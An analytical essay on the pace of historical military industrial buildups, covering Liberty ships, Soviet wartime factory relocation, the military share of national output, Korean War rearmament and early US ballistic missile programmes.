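Nearly two and a half years passed between the first contracts and the levelling off in May 1943. In August 1942 Howard Vickery, the Commission's vice-chairman, told Congress that a new yard needed about a year to "get really producing". Calship, a large yard in Los Angeles, fits that estimate. Its construction began in January 1941, it laid its first keel in May, and its first ship was ready in February 1942.

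Starting on ships before the yard was complete saved some time, but made the first ships slow to build. In January 1942 the yard in South Portland, Maine, had four ships under construction, but only three of its seven planned cranes were working. Workers were building two of the ships largely by manual welding.

Once the yards were running, the Maritime Commission's monthly deliveries grew ninefold in 16 months, from 198,000 tons in January 1942. They doubled about every five months, slightly faster than the wartime average for American tanks. These figures cover all the Commission's ships, of which Liberty ships made up about three-fifths by tonnage. Annual deliveries rose 2.4-fold, from 8.1 million tons in 1942 to 19.3 million in 1943, then fell to 16.4 million in 1944, partly because the yards built more military ships, which carry less cargo for their size.

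By mid-1942 steel had replaced shipyard capacity as the main limit. Roosevelt asked for another 3.4 million tons of shipping in late June, but the country did not have enough steel to build it. The Commission kept its two-year target at 24 million tons and cancelled boatbuilder Andrew Higgins's unfinished yard in New Orleans, where ships would have moved along four assembly lines. It also switched several yards to landing ships and escort carriers. More slipways would therefore have added little to output in 1943 unless steel production had also grown.

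The workforce had to grow as well. American shipyards, including naval and repair yards, employed 168,000 people in June 1940 and 1.72 million in December 1943. Another such expansion would start from a weak position, since the United States now builds less than 1 percent of the world's oceangoing commercial ships, according to *Liberty Yards* (Bridges, 2026).

### Experience or better equipment

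Economists have often used Liberty ships as a model case of learning by doing, or becoming more efficient through experience. A 1945 study found that labour hours per ship fell by 12 to 24 percent each time a yard doubled the number it had built, much as the learning curve for aircraft would suggest. Later work seemed to confirm that experience was the cause, because the ships' design hardly changed and neither did the yards' equipment, which researchers measured by the number of slipways.

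Thompson's 1997 draft challenges that account with records from the US National Archives. The Commission's auditors tracked spending on individual ships, so for Calship he could compare each ship's labour hours and building dates with its later structural failures. He also found the yard's monthly employment figures and the sums the Commission had approved for new equipment.

Counting slipways missed most of the investment. In early 1941, the Commission approved $9.1 million for Calship's first 14 slipways and their supporting shops, about a third of the eventual total. In January 1942, after the yard had laid 19 keels, the Commission approved $2.8 million for prefabrication shops and welding equipment. In June, after 50 keels, it approved another $1.9 million, partly for larger cranes. Investment and the number of ships built therefore rose together, with a correlation of 0.91 between their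 logarithms. Leaving the investment out of a calculation will make much of the effect of new equipment look like the effect of experience.

Thompson then divides the fall in Calship's labour hours among its possible causes. He attributes the entire 45 percent reduction over the first 20 ships to the yard's gradual completion. For later ships, he estimates that each 1 percent increase in capital cut labour hours by about 1.6 percent. After he also allows for employment, shift patterns and quality, only about 5 percent of the reduction remains unexplained on average. Thompson concludes in the draft that this leaves no room for learning by doing as a cause.

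The evidence does not support such a strong conclusion. On an 80 percent learning curve, labour hours would fall by about 62 percent between the first and twentieth ships, so experience could account for all of the early gain that Thompson attributes to the unfinished yard. His main estimates also use the number of ships built to correct for errors in the investment data. That correction is valid only if experience did not directly affect labour hours, which is the point in dispute. Because investment and experience rose together, his measure of capital may include some of the effect of experience.

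Experience may also have guided the investment. Vickery went from yard to yard telling managers what others were doing better, and often suggested new equipment. Thompson replies that Calship's major investments followed new orders instead. The yard won a contract for 109 ships on the day the Commission approved the new prefabrication shops, and one for 60 on the day it approved the larger cranes. This is good evidence that orders determined when the money came, but managers could still have used their experience to decide how to spend it.

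The published article, Thompson's (2001) *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, is more cautious. It reports that estimates of learning are sensitive to the new investment data and that yards achieved part of their productivity gain at the expense of quality, but it does not repeat the claim that nothing is left for learning to explain. Even this weaker finding matters for forecasting a buildup, because experience accumulates as a factory produces, while someone has to order, pay for and install better cranes and shops. A forecast that applies the Liberty ship learning curve to a buildup without similar investment would be too optimistic.

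A 1990 study estimated that shipyards lost 15 to 25 percent of their accumulated knowledge each month, according to kingcnut in *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*. At 15 percent a month, a yard would have only about a seventh of its knowledge left after a year. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used better data on what each yard was building and found much less forgetting, possibly none. But wartime yards were busy, so this is weak evidence of how much knowledge is lost when a production line stands idle for many years, as the Stinger missile line did.

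### A simple ship

Liberty ships could be built quickly because the Commission was willing to accept an outdated ship. Officials at first called them "five-year ships", but they remained in wide use for more than ten years after the war, according to the American Bureau of Shipping's *Workhorse of the Fleet*.

Their successor, the Victory ship, suggests how much more labour a better ship required. It carried about the same cargo at 17 knots, using turbine engines. By October 1944, yards had delivered 74 of one cargo version, at an average of 850,000 labour hours each, more than twice what the four most experienced yards needed for their later Liberty ships. Some of the gap would have closed with practice, since the first ten Liberty ships at the nine large yards had taken even more hours on average. But a version of the Victory ship with accommodation for troops needed 1,526,000 hours, about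 80 percent more than the cargo version, although the two looked much the same from outside. Interceptors and underwater sensors also need complicated equipment inside, so the Liberty ship's record may be a poor guide to how quickly they can be built.

### Cracks in the hulls

On January 16, 1943, the day-old tanker *Schenectady* split almost in two in calm water beside a dock in Oregon. Eight standard Liberty ships, a different type of vessel, had already suffered dangerous fractures, with much less publicity.

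By June 1946, 103 Liberty ships had suffered fractures that sank or endangered them, and another 291 had suffered less serious ones. Together, these ships made up about 15 percent of the fleet. A congressional subcommittee attributed only five losses to structural failure, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

Thompson's 1997 draft links the fractures to the speed of construction. Among Calship's 306 standard Liberty ships, those that took fewer labour hours were more likely to crack, even after he allows for when the yard built them. As direct labour per ship fell from 1.25 million to 350,000 hours, the predicted chance of a fracture during two and a half years of service rose from almost zero to nearly a third. Design changes in spring 1943 cut that risk to about a tenth for a ship built in the same number of hours.

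Some of the damage came from deliberate shortcuts. Yards paid bonuses for fast work, and prosecutors accused nine welders of filling grooves with loose pieces of metal and covering them with a thin weld. In early 1942 the American Bureau of Shipping, which coordinated safety inspections, had also told inspectors and yards that "early completion of serviceable ships" mattered more than full durability.

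It is harder to say how much of the problem was due to haste. From late 1942, yards made wider use of automatic welding machines, which reduced labour hours but also weakened some joints. Naval Gazing attributes the problem mainly to the design, which made cracks more likely to start and spread across welded joints, and partly to poor welding. Thompson's statistics cannot fully separate these explanations, because careless work and new machines could both reduce the hours a ship took.

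Faster building was probably worthwhile despite the repairs and lost service. Thompson estimates that these never amounted to more than the equivalent of 3 percent of the labour that Calship's first ship had required. The estimate rests on rough assumptions about each repair and does not put a value on sailors' lives, but even much higher repair costs would have been small compared with the labour saved.

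Building quickly also led yards to repeat the flaw many times before anyone corrected it. Calship had laid roughly 180 of its 336 Liberty keels by the time the design changes took effect. The defects appeared fairly soon because the ships were constantly carrying heavy loads through cold, rough seas. A similar flaw could go unnoticed for much longer in interceptors or strike drones that sat in storage until a war began. A country that had built them quickly would need to test many of them before it could count them as fielded.

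## Soviet factory relocation and the share of an economy that can go to weapons

American factories and shipyards expanded far from the fighting, but the Soviet Union had to raise arms output while German armies overran the western and southern regions where most of its specialized arms plants stood. Between 1940 and 1942, total Soviet output fell by about a third, yet tank production rose roughly ninefold. Arms output can therefore grow very fast in a shrinking economy if the government directs a much larger share of that economy to war.

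### Moving the factories east

In *Barbarossa*, the economic historian Mark Harrison (1992) writes that the Soviet government had prepared little for a retreat and that nobody had planned to evacuate factories. Soviet war plans assumed that the army would stop an invader at the border, and Stalin had executed or imprisoned officers who argued for defence in depth.

The Soviet government improvised the evacuation of its factories. On the second day of the war Stalin ordered the managers of the Kirov tank works in Leningrad to look into moving to the Urals, and a day later he set up a committee to evacuate industry from the war zone. More than 1,500 enterprises moved by the end of 1941, and a smaller wave followed in 1942, according to Harrison (2008), in *Industry and the Economy*. Nearly half went to the Urals, and most of the others went to western Siberia, central Asia, Kazakhstan or the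 area around the Volga. The move took about a million railway wagonloads and may have involved an eighth of all Soviet industrial assets. *Wartime Evacuation of Soviet Civilians, 1941-1943* gives estimates of 17 to 25 million civilian evacuees of every kind, but the number of workers who travelled with their factories is much less certain.

Restarting a relocated factory took anywhere from weeks to more than a year. The Kharkov tractor factory left in October 1941 and was delivering tanks again after seven weeks. In Chelyabinsk, in the Urals, tank production depended on a heavy press that would normally take four to six months to install. Workers slept beside it and had it running within two weeks. But some factories that moved in 1941 were still idle at the end of 1942 because they had no one to run them.

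The table gives average monthly output. The figures in the first two rows come from *Barbarossa*, and the later ones from Harrison (1998), in *The economics of World War II*. Harrison's figures count self-propelled guns with tanks and leave out non-combat aircraft.

| Period | Tanks a month | Aircraft a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 230 | 700 |
| First half of 1941 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Second half of 1941 | 800 | 1,370 |
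| 1942 | 2,030 | 1,810 |
| 1943 | 2,010 | 2,490 |
| 1944 | 2,420 | 2,770 |

Output dropped sharply during the move, which the half-year averages do not show. Aircraft output fell from more than 2,200 a month in the third quarter of 1941 to barely 1,000 in the fourth, and output of the two main tanks, the T-34 and the KV, fell from 540 to 400. If aircraft plants had held their third-quarter rate, they would have built about 3,500 more planes by the end of the year, equal to roughly seven weeks of production. The true loss was probably larger, since output had been rising. Shortages of steel, coal and electricity also contributed to the drop. In December aircraft plants met 39 percent of their plan, and aircraft engine plants 24 percent.

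Growth resumed early in 1942. By the last quarter of that year, total Soviet arms output was within 5 percent of its wartime peak, according to *Industrial mobilisation for World War II* (Harrison 2000). Tank output had roughly tripled each year for two years, then grew by only 9 percent a year for the next two. Denain and Rivière's wartime multiplier of 1.91 for Soviet tanks is close to the annual average over all four years, which combines two years of very fast growth with two of slow growth.

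### Why arms output recovered

Before the war the Soviet Union had built some heavy industry out of Germany's reach. *The southern Urals as a touchstone for Soviet wartime performance* mentions a long American intelligence report of 1943 on new plants east of the Volga, compiled by John Scott, who had worked as a welder in the steel city of Magnitogorsk in the 1930s. But arms production had stayed in the west, because it was cheaper to expand where the factories already were. The eastern regions had too little housing, power and transport for the factories moved there in 1941.

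Harrison gives more weight to mass production. During the 1930s the government forced arms factories to replace craft methods, in which engineers kept altering designs, with the production of standard, interchangeable parts. These factories built nearly 30,000 tanks and more than 40,000 military aircraft between 1930 and 1940. A high proportion of those still in stock in 1941 were soon lost or proved unusable, but the workforce had learned how to build in quantity. During the war Soviet industry made fewer models and had longer production runs than Germany, and by 1943 the average weapon cost three-fifths of what it had in 1940.

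Most of the increase in arms output came from higher output per worker. According to *The Soviet Union* (Harrison 1998), employment in specialized arms plants rose about 1.6-fold, from 1.8 million in 1940 to 2.9 million in 1944, while output per worker tripled. Together, these changes made the industry's output five times as large.

Allied aid, most of it from the American Lend-Lease programme, arrived too late to explain the surge in Soviet arms production. Net imports were worth about 5 percent of Soviet output in 1942, when arms production was already approaching its peak, and 10 percent in 1943 and 1944. Soviet factories made most of the army's weapons throughout the war, and the aid mattered most for vehicles, radios, fuel and food. It may still have prevented a collapse, since Harrison doubts the Soviet Union could have kept up its 1942 effort for more than a few months without relief.

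The relief was necessary because the government had taken so much from civilians. Output of civilian industry and agriculture fell by about 60 percent between 1940 and 1942. Investment did not cover the wear on equipment. The industrial working week rose from 48 hours to 54 or 55, and consumption per person fell by around 40 percent. The state took its share of the harvest before collective farmers could eat, which kept soldiers and arms workers supplied but left too little for everyone else. Harrison estimates that at least 2,000 civilians died prematurely on an average day in 1942, many of them in labour camps or in besieged Leningrad.

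### How much of an economy went to war

The military share of Soviet output rose from 17 percent in 1940 to 61 percent in 1942, the fastest two-year rise among the major powers. Harrison's estimates for five of these powers are below.

| Country | Peak military share | Year | Fastest rise over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 76% | 1944 | 43 points, 1942–44 |
| Germany | 70% | 1943 | 29 points, 1939–41 |
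| Soviet Union | 61% | 1942 and 1943 | 44 points, 1940–42 |
| Britain | 55% | 1943 | 38 points, 1939–41 |
| United States | 45% | 1944 | 32 points, 1941–43 |

The German share probably reached three-quarters in 1944, before the economy collapsed. The Soviet figures use prewar prices. The share would look much smaller in wartime prices, because weapons became cheaper while food became extremely expensive. The Japanese figures are available only in current prices, so the true share could be higher or lower.

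These peaks make the practical maximum of 35 to 45 percent in *What It Takes to Mobilize for War* look low for a total war. Britain kept its share above 50 percent for four years without a major breakdown in food or power supplies. But imports made up part of that share. Harrison (1988), in *Resource mobilization for World War II*, calculates a slightly higher British peak of 57 percent, which falls to 47 percent after subtracting net imports. The Soviet share for 1942 falls from 61 to 56 percent on the same basis.

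The German and Japanese economies collapsed soon after reaching the highest shares, but bombing, blockade and invasion could have ruined them even at a lower share. Britain's allocation of workers is better evidence of a limit. The country seems to have reached the most it could sustain when, for each soldier, about one worker was in the arms industry and two more were producing food, clothing and other necessities. Taking another worker for the army would have left soldiers short of weapons or arms workers short of food.

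A high military share of output also does not guarantee many weapons. Germany devoted more of its output to war than the Soviet Union did, but in 1942 it built 6,200 tanks and self-propelled guns while the Soviet Union built 24,400. That year Germany spent about 0.9 marks on munitions for every mark of military pay, while the Soviet Union spent 2.6 rubles for every ruble of pay. Low pay for Soviet conscripts exaggerates the difference, but Germany did put a larger share of its military spending into manpower.

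### The dispute over Speer

German arms output grew fastest late in the war. Production of tanks and self-propelled guns rose from 3,800 in 1941 to 18,300 in 1944, and that of combat aircraft from 8,400 to 34,100. Albert Speer, who became armaments minister in early 1942, received much of the credit for what people called a production miracle. In the traditional account, Hitler had expected short wars and held back arms production to spare civilians, until Speer reorganized industry for a long war.

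The historian Richard Overy rejected the first part of that account. German civilians were already consuming much less between 1939 and 1941, and Hitler was demanding far more weapons, but the extra resources did not produce them. The aircraft industry's workforce grew by 50 percent but its output by only 15 percent, and productivity across the munitions industry fell by a quarter.

Much of the money had gone into capacity that would add to output only later. In 1937–39, projects to replace imported oil, rubber and iron ore took 60 percent of Germany's industrial investment, and aircraft and shipbuilding another 10 percent. Harrison also finds little change in the growth rate of arms output when Speer took over. Output had risen from late 1939 to late 1940, stagnated in 1941, and then returned to roughly its earlier trend.

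Comparing spending with production supports this reading. Harrison's figures for the military share and total output imply that German military spending rose by about 38 percent between 1940 and 1941. Munitions output did not rise, according to estimates by the American economist Raymond Goldsmith that Harrison reproduces. Over the next two years, spending rose by another 39 percent while munitions output more than doubled. The increases from 1940 to 1943 were fairly similar, about 1.9-fold for spending and 2.25-fold for munitions, so production seems to have caught up with money the government had already committed.

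This comparison does not show how much credit Speer deserves. New plants may have needed time to reach full output whoever was minister, or they may have stayed inefficient without his reforms. Output also grew because Germany put more foreign labourers and prisoners of war to work. Their number in arms production rose from half a million in 1941 to 3.5 million in 1944, when they made up a third of the munitions workforce.

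### Two sources of growth in weapons output

If W is a country's annual weapons output, s its military share and Y its total output, then

W = s × Y

This treats all military output as weapons. It is a good approximation as long as weapons make up a steady part of military spending and do not become much cheaper to build. Over any period, the growth of weapons output is then the growth of the share multiplied by the growth of the economy:

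W1 / W0 = (s1 / s0) × (Y1 / Y0)

The next table applies the formula to each country's main wartime buildup, using Harrison's figures. The last column is the average annual multiplier for military spending.

| Country | Military share | Increase in share | Change in total output | Increase in military spending | Average m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1940–44 | 2% to 45% | 22.5-fold | × 1.59 | 36-fold | 2.4 |
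| Britain, 1939–43 | 15% to 55% | 3.7-fold | × 1.26 | 4.6-fold | 1.5 |
| Germany, 1939–43 | 23% to 70% | 3.0-fold | × 1.11 | 3.4-fold | 1.4 |
| Japan, 1940–44 | 22% to 76% | 3.5-fold | × 0.98 | 3.4-fold | 1.4 |
| Soviet Union, 1940–42 | 17% to 61% | 3.5-fold | × 0.66 | 2.3-fold | 1.5 |

In every country, the rising share of the economy going to weapons accounted for most of the increase in arms production. In the United States it accounted for about 87 percent of the increase on a logarithmic scale, which is the natural way to divide up growth that comes from multiplying two factors. The American starting share of 2 percent is rounded, but any value between 1.5 and 2.5 percent gives nearly the same result. The United States had by far the fastest surge, largely because it started with by far the smallest share.

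Weapons output can differ from the formula's result. Goldsmith's estimates imply that American munitions output grew 28-fold, somewhat less than military spending, because pay for a much larger army took up more of the budget. Soviet tank output grew much faster than military spending because the government favoured weapons over other military needs and factories learned to build tanks with less labour.

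Economic growth nevertheless made the American surge much easier to bear. Harrison calculates that national income grew enough to cover two-thirds of the additional war spending. This is compatible with the 87 percent figure, which measures something different. If the military share had stayed at 2 percent, growth alone would have raised military spending by only 59 percent. But raising the share to 45 percent without growth would have cut the output left for civilian use by 44 percent. With growth, that output fell by about 11 percent, and household consumption rose.

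Part of that growth was also a one-time gain, because the American economy entered the war with unemployed workers and idle factories, while the Soviet economy was already running at full capacity. A country at full employment today could not count on expanding by 59 percent in four years unless AI or another technology raised its productivity.

### Adding mobilization to rapid growth

If a country raised its military share from 4 to 40 percent in three years, a tenfold increase, its weapons output would multiply by about 2.15 each year (the cube root of 10), even if the economy did not grow at all. That rise would be fast, but the American share rose even more between 1940 and 1943, from 2 to 43 percent.

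If the economy also doubled every year, weapons output would multiply by about 4.3 each year (2.15 × 2), which is close to the wartime multiplier for American tanks. After three years, annual output would be about 80 times its starting level.

This explains how wartime production of some weapons could grow faster than Binder's automated economy, whose output multiplies by about 1.8 to 2.6 a year when it reinvests everything. During the same mobilization, an ordinary economy growing at 3 percent a year could multiply its weapons output by about 2.2 a year, which is within that range. Output of a single product can grow even faster, because a government can favour tanks or fighters over other military spending.

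The 4.3 figure is somewhat too high, because weapons compete with investment for output. If the economy's growth rate is proportional to the share of output left after military spending, the average multiplier over the three years falls to about 4.0. The slowdown matters more later. With 40 percent of output going to weapons, the economy would grow only about 1.5-fold each year instead of doubling.

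The gain from a rising share is also limited. A share of 4 percent can grow 15-fold before it reaches 60 percent, and 25-fold before it takes the entire economy. If it grew 2.15-fold a year, it would reach 60 percent after about three and a half years. If it stopped there, weapons output could then grow only as fast as the economy, apart from gains in efficiency or a further shift towards weapons within the military budget. Richer countries can spare more for war because basic necessities take up less of their output, so a highly automated economy might sustain a larger share than any wartime state did. But going from 60 to 90 percent would add only 50 percent to weapons output.

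An economy that doubled every year would grow 16-fold in four years, slightly more than the 15-fold gain from raising the share of output that goes to weapons from 4 to 60 percent. Mobilization therefore matters more than economic growth in a buildup of a few years, but growth matters more in a longer one.

The starting share also affects how much further each rival can mobilize. The United States, which spends a little over 3 percent of GDP on defence, has more room than Russia, which spends 7.5 percent. Ukraine, at almost 40 percent, could not raise its military share more than about 2.5-fold even if it gave up all civilian production.

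## Korean War rearmament: a large buildup without total war

A state seeking a disarming capability would probably have to start building it in peacetime, with its civilian economy still running. The closest large American precedent is the rearmament that followed North Korea's invasion of South Korea in June 1950. US defence spending rose from about 5 percent of GDP in fiscal 1950 to 7 percent in 1951, 13 percent in 1952 and 14 percent in 1953. The 1953 share was less than a third of the 1944 share.

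### From NSC-68 to controlled materials

Officials had made the case for rearmament before the invasion. In April 1950, a group from the State and Defense departments finished NSC-68, a report to the National Security Council. They predicted that the Soviet Union might be able to launch a decisive surprise attack by 1954, and called for a rapid expansion of nuclear and conventional forces. They thought economic growth could pay for the expansion, since Americans' consumption had risen by about a fifth between 1939 and 1944 despite the war effort.

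President Truman was not persuaded at first. In May he told reporters that the next defence budget would be smaller, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's official history, *JCS and National Policy*. After the invasion he asked Congress for an extra $10.5 billion in July and $16.8 billion in December. Most of the programme prepared for a possible war with the Soviet Union, and only a small part went to the fighting in Korea.

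The Defense Production Act of September 1950 gave the government power to put military orders first, allocate materials, lend money to industry, and control prices and wages. After China entered the war, Truman declared a national emergency and created the Office of Defense Mobilization to direct the buildup.

Almost every weapon and factory needed steel, copper or aluminium, so the government rationed all three through the Controlled Materials Plan. The Second World War version of the plan had lapsed, which left officials with no information on the supply of critical materials when the Korean War began, according to the Army War College's *U.S. Readiness*. Giving priority to military orders was fairly simple, but it was harder to decide how much metal to leave for railways, power stations and the factories that supplied the arms makers.

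The government also encouraged companies to expand by letting them write off new plants against tax in five years instead of the usual 10 to 25. It eventually approved $23.1 billion of these write-offs, according to Roderick Vawter's *Industrial Mobilization: The Relevant History* (1983). The goals included raising steel capacity from 100 to 120 million tons a year and doubling aluminium capacity, both by 1954.

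### Spare capacity in place of maximum output

The Office of Defense Mobilization explained its strategy in a 1952 statement that the State Department later published. The government chose a middle course between freezing its designs to build as many weapons as possible at once and building very few while it waited for better ones. Many weapons built to frozen designs would soon have been obsolete, but the government expected to defend itself against an attack and could not know when it would come. Output would rise to a plateau and stay there through 1953 and 1954, while the government prepared additional capacity for a full-scale war.

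Aircraft plans show how large that reserve was meant to be. The existing schedule would peak at 21 million pounds of airframe a month, while the Air Force calculated that a global war would require 86 million. American industry had averaged about 92 million in 1944. Most plants would work a single shift, so they could expand quickly by adding two more. Tripling the planned peak would still yield only 63 million pounds, so the Air Force also wanted 45 to 60 plants in reserve. Some of these would make civilian goods until a war began.

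In January 1953, a committee led by Harold Vance, a former president of the carmaker Studebaker, recommended that wherever possible the country build spare capacity instead of stockpiling finished weapons, because weapons go out of date faster than the machines that make them. The committee estimated that spending $500 million in advance on slow-to-build tools for making aircraft would add $18 billion to production in the first two years of a war.

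The armed forces were less willing to pay for spare capacity than for weapons. Congress voted $250 million for reserve tools in fiscal 1954, but the services spent none of it. The next year the Army and Navy spent $15.4 million of another $100 million, and the Air Force returned the rest. Vawter notes that much of the equipment bought in the 1950s was still in place three decades later.

Spare capacity shortens the delay before output can grow, but it doesn't add to the fielded force until it produces weapons. A state planning a disarming capability could use the same policy to finish the slowest work, building plants and tools, before it produced many weapons. Its rivals might still notice the plants, and the state would have to keep paying for idle machines.

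### The lag between money and weapons

Congress provided money much faster than the armed forces could spend it. The first two rows below come from Truman's April 1951 budget request (Truman Library, 1951), and the third comes from the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Fiscal years ended on June 30.

| Fiscal year | New money voted or requested | Expected spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1951 | $47.6 billion | $19.4 billion |
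| 1952 | $60.7 billion | $39.5 billion |
| 1953 | $46.6 billion | $51.2 billion |

Over the first two years, the government expected to spend only about 54 cents for each dollar of new money. Spending overtook new money in the third year, as factories delivered what the armed forces had ordered earlier.

Deliveries of military items between June 1950 and September 1951 totaled $14 billion, less than $1 billion a month. Deliveries of equipment had reached $1.8 billion a month by March 1952, and officials expected about $3 billion a month early in 1953. Charles Wilson, the director of defense mobilization, reported that output had risen fivefold by September 1951. That increase was as fast as many wartime surges, but output started from a very low level, and the fivefold figure measures value at a time when weapons were becoming much more expensive.

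Aircraft output rose more slowly. The United States planned to build 4,500 planes in 1951, but by November it was on course to build 3,800, according to Time's *Boiler Trouble*. Production passed 800 a month by July 1952, more than three times the 1950 level, and was almost 1,000 a month by January 1953.

The government aimed for enough capacity to build 35,000 tanks a year. Yet in 1952 it had approved or proposed capacity for only half of the 2,150 M-48 hulls a month that a full-scale war would require. It had delayed building a plant until engineers finished testing a hull made from eleven pieces instead of one.

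The armed forces again gained people before they had the equipment for them. They grew from about 1.45 million in June 1950 to roughly 3.6 million by spring 1952, but Defense Secretary Robert Lovett warned Congress that a proposed spending limit would leave the Army without full equipment until after 1953.

### Stretching the schedule

George Marshall, Lovett's predecessor, had planned a gradual buildup over three years at a cost of about $130 billion. Time's *Half Speed Ahead* described this in 1951 as running production at roughly half speed. Industry could not keep up with even that schedule. Harold Boyer, head of the Aircraft Production Board, visited the aircraft plants and found that the schedules called for more machine tools than toolmakers could supply. Some plants were using scarce metal for parts that could not go into a finished plane for months.

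Time's *What's Do-Able* reported that the armed forces therefore cut their schedules for the following year by an average of 20 percent. The target for one bomber fell from 20 a month to 15, but the factory was building only 10 a month.

The White House caused a second delay. The armed forces asked for $71 billion in new money for fiscal 1953, enough to move towards an Air Force of 143 wings (large units of aircraft and crews), up from 48 in June 1950. On December 28, 1951, Truman decided to spread the buildup over a longer period. International tension had eased, the government faced a large deficit, and raw materials were short. The armed forces also had $38 billion from the previous two years that they had not yet committed to contracts.

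The Joint Chiefs calculated that the decision would delay the 143-wing force until 1956, and told Lovett that the country would be in the greatest danger around 1954. The Air Force never reached 143 wings, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *We’re Heading for A 110-Wing Air Force*. Aviation Week (1952) reported that by December 1952 the Air Force expected production of its planes to peak at 800 a month the following spring and fall to 300 a month in 1956.

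### Running short of ammunition

Ammunition was much simpler to make than jet aircraft, but it also ran short. Many officials thought the large US stocks left from the Second World War would be enough, but much of that ammunition was unusable or of the wrong type. The industry that made ammunition had also almost shut down.

In the summer of 1950 the Army asked for $2.4 billion to replace the ammunition it expected to fire and to restart production. The Army cut the request to $374 million after Defense Department officials objected. In September, American forces landed behind enemy lines at Inchon, and the war seemed almost over. Defense Secretary George Marshall told budget planners to assume that fighting would end by June 1951. China's intervention in November proved that assumption wrong, but new production took 18 to 24 months to organize. The first small quantities of new shells arrived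 in mid-1952, and the main increase came in 1953.

Demand, meanwhile, kept growing. American forces in Korea fired an average of 62,616 mortar and artillery rounds a day in 1952, according to Time's *Ammunition Shortage*. The Army also raised the stock it wanted in the region. For 155-mm howitzers, it increased the planned daily use from 20 rounds per gun to 40 and the minimum reserve from 45 days' supply to 60. The number of guns also grew, from 226 in February 1951 to 420 in September 1952. Together, these changes raised the minimum reserve from about 203,000 rounds to just over a million, a quarter of the roughly 4 million that the United States had worldwide.

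In March 1953 General James Van Fleet, who was about to retire after commanding American ground forces in Korea for 22 months, told senators that his troops had been short of ammunition throughout. General Lawton Collins, the Army's chief of staff, agreed that the Army had rationed some types and that reserves were too small, but denied that soldiers at the front had run out. They disagreed partly about what counted as a shortage. In the autumn of 1951, for example, the supply of 105-mm howitzer shells fell from 175 days to 85, mostly because the estimate of daily use rose. The number of shells fell by only 8 percent.

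The Senate Armed Services Committee sided with Van Fleet and set up an inquiry under Senator Margaret Chase Smith. After nine days of hearings in April, her subcommittee criticized the whole chain of command but had trouble determining who was responsible. Congress had granted almost every request for ammunition money, so the early delay came mainly from what officials chose to request. Later delays had industrial causes. Toolmakers promised machines they could not deliver on time, and a typical round had about 15 components, any one of which could hold up assembly.

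### The pace compared with 1940–1942

The next table uses the earlier aircraft figures for the Second World War. The starting rate for 1950 is an estimate based on output in July 1952, which was a little over three times as high.

| Measure | From 1940 | From 1950 |
|---|---|---|
| Military aircraft a month, first year | 502 | about 250 |
| Military aircraft a month, two years later | 3,973 | just over 800 |
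| Average annual multiplier for aircraft | 2.8 | about 1.75 |
| Military share of output over three years | 2% to 43% | 5% to 14% |

The Korean War multiplier is close to the multiplier of 1.7 for American and European artillery shells since 2022, another increase without total mobilization. But growth in the 1950s soon stopped because the government had planned a plateau.

The number of planes built understates the size of the Korean War buildup. Time reported that many weapons cost ten times as much as they had in 1944, and that some cost 40 times as much. Nearly all took longer to make. The new jets had many faults. One factory had about 100 fighters waiting for replacement pumps. A badly made thread-cutting die led the Air Force to ground most of its jet fighters while inspectors checked every screw.

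### Limited aims and industrial limits

War on the Rocks notes that Truman never tried to mobilize the whole economy or displace consumer production. When the Army asked Cadillac to build tanks, the company used an empty bomber plant in Cleveland and left its car factories unchanged, according to Time's *Marching Orders*. Output of cars and other durable goods fell in 1951, but total consumer spending, adjusted for inflation, was only slightly below its 1950 level.

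Avoiding total mobilization made some industrial shortages worse. In a total war, the government could have taken workers, metal and machine tools from civilian factories, but in 1951 arms makers had to compete for them in a fully employed economy. Machine tools were especially scarce because the government had sold off its wartime surplus cheaply after 1945, which left toolmakers with few orders and drove some out of business. The government later guaranteed to buy about 87,000 new tools if no one else did. By 1958 industry had bought all but 400 of them, so a similar guarantee before the war might have cost little.

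Industrial limits seem to have mattered most in the first 18 months. The armed forces had more money than they could use, and aircraft output was about 16 percent below plan. A higher budget in 1951 would probably have produced few extra weapons that year. After Truman's decision in December, the budget became a tighter limit. The Office of Defense Mobilization wrote in its 1952 statement that a larger programme would be economically feasible if the armed forces needed it and the public supported it. But it had earlier advised that material shortages ruled out the armed forces' full $71 billion request. The economy could therefore have supported more than the $52 billion Truman requested, but probably not $71 billion without deeper cuts in civilian production.

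The planned peak for aircraft was about a quarter of what the Air Force said it would need in a global war, while the industrial problems of 1951 cut schedules by only about a fifth. By that measure, limited aims explain most of the gap between the Korean War buildup and a full mobilization. This probably overstates their role, since industry might not have been able to meet the Air Force's requirement.

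The United States in 1941 is a better comparison, because it had also mobilized only partly. It spent about 11 percent of its output on war, a little less than in 1952, and had about half as much industrial capacity. Yet it built more than 1,600 military aircraft a month, about twice as many as in July 1952. Limited aims cannot explain that difference. In 1941 the planes were simpler, many workers were still unemployed, and British and French orders had already paid for some of the factories. A modern state that mobilized only partly would probably be more like the United States of 1952, with complicated weapons and few idle workers, unless AI and robots could supply the missing labour.

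## Ballistic missiles and Polaris: developing and producing at the same time

The planes, tanks and shells of the Korean War were mostly new versions of weapons that American manufacturers already knew how to make. A disarming capability might depend on interceptors or sensors that nobody has built, and a country cannot produce those in quantity until engineers have developed them. The American ballistic missile programmes of 1954 to 1963 are a good test of how long that takes when a government is in a hurry but has not mobilized its economy.

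### How long each missile took

Atlas, Titan I and Minuteman were intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) based in the United States. Thor had a shorter range and was based in Britain. Polaris was the Navy's missile for submarines. Most of the Air Force dates below come from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ten Crucial Years' Highlights of the USAF Missile Program* (1964). "First flight" means the first attempt, except for Titan I, where it means the first success. "In service" means the first full squadron was operational or the first submarine had left on patrol.

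| Missile | Go-ahead | First flight | In service | Months to first flight | Months from flight to service | Total months | Planned force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thor | Dec. 1955 | Jan. 1957 | June 1959 | 13 | 29 | 42 | 60 missiles |
| Atlas | May 1954 | June 1957 | Aug. 1960 | 37 | 38 | 75 | 132 launchers |
| Titan I | Oct. 1955 | Feb. 1959 | May 1962 | 40 | 39 | 79 | 54 launchers |
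| Minuteman | Feb. 1958 | Feb. 1961 | Feb. 1963 | 36 | 24 | 60 | 805 missiles |
| Polaris | Dec. 1956 | Sept. 1958 | Nov. 1960 | 21 | 26 | 47 | 656 missiles on 41 submarines |

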